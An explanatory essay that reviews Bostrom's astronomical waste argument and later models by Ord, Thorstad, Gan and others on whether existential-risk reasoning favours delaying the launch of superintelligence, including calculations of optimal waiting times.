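# Astronomical waste as an argument for AI safety over AI speed

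## Why Bostrom's 2003 argument puts safety before speed

Astronomical waste is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the loss of possible worthwhile lives while the resources of the universe go unused. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom tried to estimate what humanity loses by being slow to settle space. He concluded that anyone who cares about those lives should work on making sure that humanity gets to space at all, and should worry very little about getting there sooner. He held this view even though his estimate of the loss is so large that it seems to favor advancing technology as fast as possible.

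The paper is about technology in general, but people now cite it in disputes over AI, where extra time may make the technology safer but also delays its benefits. Supporters of a pause (a deliberate, temporary halt or slowdown in developing or deploying advanced AI) can appeal to Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed. Accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible, answer that delay also does harm, because people will die before the benefits arrive.

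Bostrom's argument relies on the concept of existential risk, which he had set out a year earlier. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy intelligent life originating on Earth, or to permanently and drastically limit its potential. Human extinction is the obvious example, but a permanent worldwide tyranny would also count.

The argument also depends on whose lives count. On the impersonal view, all possible future lives count, including those that exist only if we act in a certain way, so it is a loss if a happy life never begins. The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, so a life that never begins is not a loss to anyone. Bostrom takes the impersonal view in his main argument, though later in the same paper he reaches a different result for people alive now.

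### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom confines himself to the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars. From published designs for very advanced computers he takes a figure of 10⁴² operations per second for the machinery that one star could power. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating a mind's surroundings adds little to that. The rest is multiplication and division:

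- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second = 10⁵⁵ operations per second
- 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second for each mind = 10³⁸ minds running at once

If a life lasts about a century, a century of delay forfeits about 10³⁸ lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so this is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Many readers will doubt that a simulated mind is a life, so Bostrom repeats the calculation for biological humans. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives.

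On either count, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could. Bostrom grants that this looks like an argument for settling space as quickly as possible.

### Why safety wins anyway

An existential catastrophe could stop humanity from ever colonizing space. That would lose all of the future's potential value, whereas a delay would lose only a very small fraction of it.

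Bostrom gives the result without the algebra, which is short. Let T be the number of years for which a settled universe would last, v the value of each of those years, and p the chance of getting that far. The expected value of the future is p × v × T. Now suppose a precaution raises the chance of success by Δp but costs d years of delay. The precaution breaks even when

(p + Δp) × v × (T − d) = p × v × T, which gives d = T × Δp / (p + Δp).

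Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, Δp is one percentage point, and success is otherwise nearly certain, then d is 10 million years. If the initial chance of success is only 50%, d is almost 20 million years for the same Δp, because delay does no harm in the cases where humanity dies out anyway. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years".

The value of a second, v, cancels out, so the exchange rate between safety and speed is the same whether a second is worth 10²⁹ lives or 10¹³. People can therefore use it without settling the status of simulated minds. The choice between safety and speed depends only on how long the future lasts compared with the delay. The huge numbers matter when someone compares either goal with a different one, such as fighting malaria.

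On these figures, a year's delay loses about one part in a billion of the future's value. A precaution that takes a year is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one in a billion. People can realistically cause or prevent delays of only years or decades, so Bostrom tells utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, later measured the loss from waiting by how many galaxies the expansion of space carries out of reach, even for something travelling at the speed of light. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that humanity could still affect a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year, so the sphere loses roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume annually, or about three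 galaxies. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the total, and losing 1% would take 50 million years. By that measure, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of some 50 million years, five times Bostrom's figure.

Ord counts galaxies moving out of reach, while Bostrom counts years lost from a finite future. These losses are separate, but even together they give little reason to hurry. In an earlier book, *The precipice*, Ord (2020) considered whether the receding galaxies call for "a grand strategy of haste" and concluded that the relative loss is too slow to justify one. His numbers depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. If that model is wrong, the limits could be quite different.

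### What the argument takes for granted

One of Bostrom's stated moral assumptions is that value adds up across lives, so a person's happiness does not count for less because many other people are happy too. He thinks his argument works if this is true of a significant part of what is good.

Some people think value has a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, describes a future with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people and observes that, by common sense, this future already has a large share of all possible value. On such a view, losing trillions of potential lives per second of delay matters less. Safety still takes priority over speed, perhaps by a wider margin, because a civilisation can reach the ceiling even if it starts late, but not if it goes extinct.

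The article seriously weakens a stronger claim, Bostrom's maxim "Minimize existential risk!". Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse forever. The maxim favours the government, even though expected value is lower with it (0.95) than without it (0.99). Bostrom compared whether humanity settles space with when it does so, but left out how well things go afterwards. His argument therefore ranks safety above speed, but not survival above everything else.

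Bostrom also assumes that future lives will be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think present lives are worthwhile and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably arrange tolerable conditions. Someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness would have to reverse the argument and count delay as a gain.

The assumption about discounting is more delicate. Bostrom says that his conclusion holds even with some discounting of future goods, but the 10-million-year figure allows almost none. If value counts for 1% less with each year that passes, for example, even an endless future is worth only about 100 years at today's rate, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay. At a discount rate of 0.1%, it justifies about ten. Utilitarians usually refuse to discount at all, because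 they think a person's happiness matters equally whenever it occurs. But a steady risk of extinction reduces the expected value of the future in exactly the same way as a discount rate, even for those who reject discounting on moral grounds.

### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad asks how much reducing existential risk is worth if the risk recurs. In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same chance r of extinction. Cutting this century's risk by an amount f is then worth f × v / r. A given cut is therefore worth less when the risk is higher, because people who survive this century face the same risk in the next. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar result in an economic model of altruism between generations, where a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

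Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value compared with other good causes. His formula can also be used to test Bostrom's estimate of how much delay a gain in safety justifies. If the risk is 20% per century, close to what many worried researchers estimate for this century, and never falls, the future lasts about five centuries on average, counting the present one. One percentage point of five centuries is five years, so the same improvement in safety that justified 10 million years of delay in Bostrom's estimate justifies only five years under these assumptions.

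The table repeats the calculation for other levels of later risk. It assumes, as Thorstad's simplest model does, that every century is equally valuable.

| Risk in each later century | Average length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point of survival now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.00001% | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

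Bostrom's figure thus needs later risk to fall to about one in ten million per century.

One objection is that later centuries would be more valuable than this one, since Bostrom expects humanity to fill a supercluster. Thorstad also considers this case. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, and risk stays at 20%, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth (from 20% to 18%) is worth 4.5 times the present century. With cubic growth, which steady expansion through space in all directions might produce, the same cut is worth about 60 times the present century. These values are much higher than when all centuries are equally valuable, but still far from astronomical.

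Thorstad (2023) explains why the problem is easy to miss in a companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Adding a percentage point to the chance that humanity *eventually* succeeds is harder than it sounds, because that chance depends on surviving the risks of every century. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century has to stay below about two in a million. People alive today can do something about the dangers of this century and perhaps the next few, but they have much less influence over those of the year 500,000.

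At five years per percentage point, a one-year delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a fifth of a point. A delay could easily achieve that or fall short, so the margin is no longer large enough to settle the ranking of safety over speed whatever the details. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) summarizes the 2003 paper in fairly guarded terms, writing that very long delays "can theoretically be impersonally optimal" if they lower existential risk.

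### The time of perils

The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that risk is high now because humanity has acquired dangerous technology before learning to manage it, and that risk will fall permanently to a low level if humanity survives this period. If the period ended with this century and civilisation then lasted a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would again be worth around 10 million years.

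Thorstad accepts the logic if the perilous period is short and the risk after it is tiny. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a single weekend has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it, but if the same daily odds last a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day. In his model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the peril lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01%, but only a tenth of one century if the peril lasts fifty centuries.

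He also doubts the reasons people give for expecting such a drop. Those who hope humanity will grow wiser give few details. In economic models where richer societies buy more safety, the danger comes from consumption, but most of the worry is about new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from natural hazards at only one in ten thousand for the next century, compared with one in six for all risks together. An engineered disease could also travel with the settlers.

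These are good reasons not to be confident in the hypothesis, but the argument doesn't require confidence. Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, points out that using a constant rate of extinction makes sense only if we are sure the rate is constant. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate economics, used 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Rendall thinks that chance is much too low, and suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

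The effect on the exchange rate is large. Suppose there is a 5% chance that surviving this century leads to a billion safe years, and a 95% chance that risk stays at 20% per century forever. A percentage point of survival is then worth 5% of 10 million years, or 500,000 years, plus only about five years from the scenario where risk stays high. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the same argument with more pessimistic numbers. He allows a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible at all, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity first. Together these divide the 10 million years by 100, which would still leave 100,000 years.

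Rendall told a reader that his 5% is a subjective judgement. The conclusion holds even if the figure is far too high, because the credence has to fall to around one in a million before the exchange rate is back to a few years. Thorstad gives reasons to think lasting safety unlikely, but nothing he says supports a probability that low. So the reply seems to succeed on its own terms for readers who are willing to let an improbable but enormous future dominate their calculations. Not everyone is, and the argument becomes harder to accept as the probability shrinks.

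It also changes what the argument is about. A commenter on the Bentham's Bulldog post objected that the case for reducing risk must now also assume that some technology, handled well, can remove nearly all the other dangers. Both replies to Thorstad propose advanced AI as that technology. Thorstad mentions the possibility in a footnote but sets it aside, saying it raises too many questions about AI to settle in a single paper.

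## What must be added to turn it into a case for slower AI

If advanced AI could remove most of the other dangers, then delaying it also prolongs those dangers, so slower development is not automatically safer. The 2003 argument implies that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth up to 10 million years of delay, but it doesn't establish whether delaying AI would reduce the total risk. Someone could accept every step of the 2003 paper and still want AI as fast as possible, because they expect a nuclear war or an engineered plague to happen first if AI is delayed.

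The argument favours slower AI only if three further claims are true:

- Waiting lowers launch risk, the probability that deploying superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all intellectual tasks) at a given time causes an existential catastrophe.
- Waiting adds less risk from other sources than it takes away from the launch.
- The wait ends.

Time lowers launch risk only if people use it, for example to learn how to control AI systems or to agree on who may build them. A pause that stops careful developers while careless ones catch up could raise the risk. The pause also has to end. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. If humanity survives on Earth but never develops mature technology, it loses nearly all the future lives that the 2003 paper was about. All three claims are empirical, and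 the huge number of possible lives doesn't help settle any of them.

### How effective altruists have applied it

A number of people in effective altruism, the movement that seeks the most good per unit of effort, have given Bostrom's argument as their main reason for working on existential risk. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He also showed that the argument doesn't depend on settling space. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people could still live. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives.

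Bostrom is more careful about speed in the 2013 paper. He calls a delay of several million years "brief", but says only that the quickest route to advanced technology may not be the best. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair. If the rocket burns just enough fuel to hover, it will crash when the fuel runs out, so it needs enough thrust to escape Earth's gravity. The comparison is compatible with a slower or safer route, but it counts against stopping permanently.

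A year later, in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) applied the idea to particular technologies. He recommended differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. He wanted faster progress on controlling AI and slower progress in computer hardware, since cheap computing would bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. He thought AI should probably arrive "a little bit slower than it's likely to do by default". He also wanted the leading project to be years ahead of its nearest rival, so that it could slow down near the end without being overtaken.

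That preference is modest, and Bostrom said he would want to try AI as soon as possible if nanotechnology were about to wipe everyone out. He preferred superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology in any case, because superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not remove the danger from superintelligence. So his case for slower AI already depended on how large the other risks were. *Differential technological development*, an early attempt to quantify this, used survey estimates of various risks in a simple model. It found that speeding up AI could easily reduce the total risk of the most extreme catastrophes, but that other plausible values for a few parameters gave the opposite answer.

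*The case for reducing existential risks*, a 2017 article by Benjamin Todd for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, brought the argument for prioritising survival to a wider audience. It includes AI among the main dangers, combining a 75% chance of human-level AI within a century with a 5% chance that the result is extremely bad, for about a 4% chance of an extremely bad outcome. It also calculates that a 3% risk of extinction means 300 million expected deaths in a world of 10 billion people, without counting future generations. This is a strong reason to work on AI safety but a weaker reason to slow AI down, because finding a way to make AI safer can lower launch risk without delaying AI.

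In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead separated three ways of doing good: immediate benefits such as curing a child's blindness, speeding up development, and "trajectory changes", which alter the course of the future for a very long time. Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change, but a better constitution or a shift in moral values might also be trajectory changes. Bostrom had argued that preventing existential catastrophe matters more than speed or immediate benefits, but Beckstead thought he had not shown that it matters more than every other trajectory change. Beckstead therefore proposed replacing "reduce existential risk" with the broader aim of improving the world's trajectory.

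Bostrom replied that a permanent and radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe, and that many good civilisations might end up close to the best possible course anyway. The disagreement is partly about whether surviving civilisations tend to converge on something excellent. Survival is a good target if they do, but it misses large differences in how good the future could be if civilisations can settle permanently into anything from mediocre to wonderful.

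Forethought has since developed the second possibility. Its 2025 series *Better Futures* argues that survival is not the only thing worth improving, and *Beyond Existential Risk* expects that people alive today may see a distribution of power or a set of values become effectively permanent. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on more than whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It imagines the past century's inventions arriving in ten years, while people think no faster than before. At that pace, President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes this fast.

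If we count risks other than extinction, a delay has more possible benefits but also more possible harms. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* argues that a pause would give the world time to prepare for many kinds of risk from AI, including totalitarianism. But a pause that left worse people in charge of the technology could permanently damage the future without making extinction any more likely.

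### How long to wait

A simple model shows how the claims about risk fit together. Let p be the launch risk today and r the safety progress rate, the fraction by which launch risk falls with each year of waiting. Let h be the background existential risk, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from any other cause while superintelligence is not yet launched. Suppose a successful launch ends all those other dangers and a failed one loses everything. If humanity launches after t years, its chance of success is

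e^(−ht) × (1 − p × e^(−rt)).

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, which shrinks every year. The second is the chance that the launch goes well, which grows every year as safety improves. Waiting pays as long as the second part grows by a larger percentage than the first part shrinks. The best moment to launch comes when the yearly proportional gain has fallen to h, and solving for it gives

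t* = (1/r) × ln(p(r + h) / h).

If the result is negative, launching at once is best. Damon Binder set out this kind of model in 2021. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a related condition for a single AI developer.

Suppose, for illustration, that launch risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year (a continuous rate of r = 0.105). An immediate launch would have an 80% chance of success. The table shows how long it is best to wait, given different yearly losses from waiting. In the top row, the only loss is Bostrom's lost time, about one part in a billion of the future's value per year, which enters the formula the same way a risk does.

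| Yearly cost of waiting (h) | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part in a billion | 160 years | 1 in 100 million | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84% |
| 2.6% or more | None | 20% | 80% |

The main limit on how long to wait is background risk, and hardly ever the wasted stars. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 29 years, and counting the wasted stars shortens it by about five minutes. Even with no background risk, the best wait is 160 years rather than millions, because by then there is almost no launch risk left to remove. Bostrom's exchange rate can be used to work out how much delay a gain in safety would be worth, but not whether a gain of that size is available.

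A background risk of 0.1% a year is a reasonable starting point. Ord's estimates for this century, which 80,000 Hours reproduces, put the risk from AI at one in ten, and his figures for everything else add up to roughly 9%, or a little under 0.1% a year. The Stern Review assumed about the same rate. But nobody knows the rate well, and someone who expects engineered pandemics to become cheap to create within a decade could defend 1% a year.

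The best waiting time depends more on the rate of safety progress than on the size of the launch risk. Raising the launch risk from 20% to 50% lengthens the 29-year wait only to 38 years. If launch risk falls by 1% a year instead of 10%, the best wait at a background risk of 0.1% is 79 years, and it raises the chance of success by only four percentage points. With the same 1% decline and a background risk of 1%, it is better not to wait.

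For this reason, comparing the total risk from AI with the total risk from everything else can be misleading. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower overall risk when AI's share of that risk is relatively high. But in this model there is no reason to wait if the launch risk is 90% and never falls, and there is good reason to wait if it is 5% and halves every year.

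The model also shows how competitors in a race can launch AI too early even if they are all rational. A government that fears destruction by a rival may face a yearly risk of 1% to its own survival while humanity faces 0.1%. That government would launch once the risk from launching had fallen to 8.7%, although humanity would do better to wait until it was below 1%.

Some of the assumptions favour launching. With a constant background risk, humanity is certain to die out eventually if it never launches, so even a launch with very poor odds is better than never launching. If humanity could become safe in some other way, such as through better defences against pandemics, longer waits would make sense and never launching might be best. But a yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent would shorten the wait, just as background risk does.

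### Whether growth makes the world safer

Some economists think waiting is more dangerous than this, because economic growth ends the risky period. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020), existential risk first rises as technology becomes powerful enough to destroy civilisation, then falls as people become rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the long-run odds of survival, and even a short stagnation could deprive humanity of much of its future.

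*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a successor to that paper, explains the reasoning more simply. It first assumes that the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is then the danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there, so a civilisation that moves through the levels twice as fast faces half the total risk. If later technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed and moving faster does no harm. Stopping is the worst choice, even at a fairly safe level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. People might face less danger each year than they do now, but they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

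This is a good argument against slowing all technology. It is much less good against slowing AI, for reasons that appear in the same paper. The result holds only when every technology that affects risk speeds up together. In one of the paper's examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while risky technology accelerates, and the acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero. A pause in AI development is deliberately unbalanced in the opposite direction, since it holds back one technology while safety research and medicine continue. (They might continue more slowly, if they had come to rely on better AI.)

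The result also concerns the danger of remaining at a certain level of technology, whereas launching superintelligence is more like a single dangerous experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the effect of speed is ambiguous in such cases. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, as in Russian roulette, doing the experiments sooner does not change the total risk, and stopping before the worst of them makes people safer. Waiting also helps if people learn how to do the experiment more safely in the meantime.

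Competition also weakens the idea that richer societies will buy more safety. In an online discussion of the earlier model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's main objection, which is that the model treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world. In practice, companies and governments compete, and each gets the benefit of moving faster while everyone shares the danger.

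The claim has become more moderate over time. According to the abstract of a newer version, which Marginal Revolution posted as *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". So growth can be either too slow or too fast for safety. This fits the timing model, where some wait is often best, but rarely a very long one.

### What a month of waiting buys

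Gan's paper models a leading AI company during the period when a delay might matter most, from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Using numbers mainly from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the paper assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Many people would put the danger far lower, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%.

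In the model, some of the danger comes from having a capable AI system in use, and this danger builds up every month. The rest comes from each step to a stronger system, and is the same however quickly the company takes that step. Slowing down therefore increases the first danger without reducing the second, so it makes people safer only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time to compensate.

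A short pause is worth taking when m × A is greater than w, where A is the total danger still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of running the current system for that month. At the start of the period, a month's pause removes about 50 times as much danger as it adds. This ratio then falls as the current system grows more dangerous and the danger ahead shrinks. If safety research continues at its usual level during the pause, pausing stops being worthwhile after about month 16.

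These benefits depend heavily on Gan's assumption that safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger each month, almost as much as the illustration above allowed in a year. Gan treated strict regulation as a year's pause and chose the rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that such regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The rate isn't based on measurements of safety research, so the model can show what follows if the research is that productive but is no evidence that the research is. If the research produces nothing, rules that limit the computing power for AI development and so stretch the 18 months to 30 raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

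A full stop differs from a slowdown because computing power keeps growing while the company waits. Even if nobody learns anything during a 12-month pause at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, since the company later moves through the dangerous levels faster. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13. The benefit of an early pause assumes that taking a step quickly is no more dangerous than taking it slowly. Many people who worry about an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power that allows a sudden jump when a pause ends, would reject that assumption.

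Gan also compares a later pause with an earlier one of the same length. The later pause is better only if the extra protection it gives after it begins outweighs both the protection the earlier pause would have given in the meantime and any added danger from pausing with a more capable system already running. Waiting can be better if stronger AI makes safety research more productive, or if lessons learned on weak systems stop applying to strong ones.

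In Gan's main scenario neither is true, and it is best to pause immediately. A year in which the company moves its development computing into safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what people learn at the start is useless by the end, the best time to begin is just after month nine. That leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The gain is small, and waiting for it is risky when the dates are uncertain, because at full speed three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

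## The case for speed from the lives of people alive today

In the models so far, waiting does serious harm only if something destroys humanity in the meantime. But about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could have saved them, anyone who cares mainly about people already alive has a reason to hurry. That reason carries little weight on the impersonal view.

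In the fourth part of *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom asks what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. The answer depends on whether anyone now alive could live to see space settled. If nobody could, extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive. Bostrom thought this loss comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but would not outrank everything else.

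People alive today have far more to lose if some of them could live for billions of subjective years. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given how badly people forecast technology, and even a small chance of such a long life might be worth an enormous amount to the person who has it. Extinction would destroy that chance, but so would dying of old age shortly before a cure arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die before the cure is developed.

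People not yet born hardly affect the balance. Changing the pace of technology changes which children people have, so almost nobody in the far future would have existed under a different policy. On this view, the policy therefore neither harms nor benefits them.

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 reading-group summary, he argues that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad on the impersonal view, but that the person-affecting view favours speed because advanced technology may save people who would otherwise die within the century.

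### Surgery with poor odds

The 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* quantifies this trade-off for people alive today. It doesn't retract the 2003 conclusion, because it doesn't include an impersonal analysis. Bostrom had planned one but left it for future work "which might never get done". He also told a critic that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct.

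The paper opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette other writers have used. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient faces a small risk of death every day, and the risk adds up. It may make sense to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

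Bostrom's first calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

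(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 97%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also warned a commenter that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading, since the calculation only shows where life expectancy breaks even. The choice between now and never is also artificial, since he notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually.

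### How long people alive today should wait

If safety improves with time, people can do better than launching at once. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. As in the earlier timing model, p is today's launch risk and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. Someone alive today who waits t years for the launch can expect to live for another

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p × e^(−rt)) / m₁ years.

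The first part is the time people live while waiting. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at launch by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is largest when

t* = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years.

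This is nearly the impersonal formula, with people's own death rate in place of background existential risk. The extra −m₁ appears because a year of waiting is also a year of life. It makes little difference, since without it the wait would be 5 months instead of 8. In this model, the two moral views differ mainly in one number, the yearly risk during the wait. With the same launch risk and rate of safety progress, a yearly background risk of 0.1% gave a wait of 29 years.

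The table gives the best wait for other values, recalculated from the formula.

| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

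For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, this report uses about 31.4 years instead of the 14.3 printed in Bostrom's paper. A commenter worked out the correction, and the formula gives the same result.

Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and safety progress is slow but still worth waiting for. They are shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because too many people would die for too little reduction in risk. At 10% progress a year, the rule is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Starting with a risk of 50% rather than 20% lengthens the wait, but the launch still carries nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

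### A check on the death rate

The 2.5% annual death rate doesn't fit the figure of 170,000 deaths a day. In a population of 8.2 billion, it would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual 62 million. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left are equally likely to die in each of those years, but most of the deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old. The harm of a short wait depends on how many people die during it, so the 2.5% rate overstates that harm.

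The true death rate is about 0.76% a year and will rise as the people now alive grow older. If, for illustration, it averages between 0.85% and 1% over the next decade and the rest of the model stays the same, the 8-month wait becomes roughly 8 to 10 years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to 7 or 8%. So even for someone who cares only about people alive today, the simple model supports a much longer delay than the one in Bostrom's table.

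### Patience, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds other things that people might care about. The table shows two of his cases as he adds these things one at a time. In both cases, launch risk falls by 10% a year and the death rate is his original one.

| What the model counts | Launch risk 20% | Launch risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Also a 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
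| Also life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Also caution about gambling with one's life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, while the danger of dying at launch is close. If life after launch is also much better, discounting shortens the wait, because people want the better life sooner. With life twice as good and a 50% risk of dying at launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

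A better quality of life after launch shortens the optimal wait only up to a limit. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, even an infinitely good life after launch wouldn't justify launching at once if the risk were above about 34%, because people would still do better to wait and improve their chances of reaching that life.

The last row accounts for the fact that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom models this by making each extra year worth less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. This lengthens the waits somewhat.

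These additions also make the death rate matter less. With the discount and the better quality of life, but without the added caution, using a 1% death rate changes the best choice in the 20% case from launching now to waiting about a year and a half. The correction still favours delay, but once people discount the future, impatience provides much of the reason to launch early that deaths provided in the simpler model.

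People also have conflicting interests in the launch date, which an average doesn't show. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old probably can't. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain from an earlier date, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors launching sooner than his main results suggest.

He considers an opposing view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more. This would favour the young and lengthen the optimal wait significantly. He thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would trade at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

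### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety has improved at a steady rate so far, but Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely. At that point researchers can study the system itself and use it to help with the research, instead of working on weaker systems and guessing which lessons will carry over. Bostrom assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pace from before the system was built, and finally a long period of little improvement.

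Under these assumptions, the best pause usually comes after the system exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. Speeding up development to reach the productive period sooner can even be worthwhile. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where the system would normally take five years to build, the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

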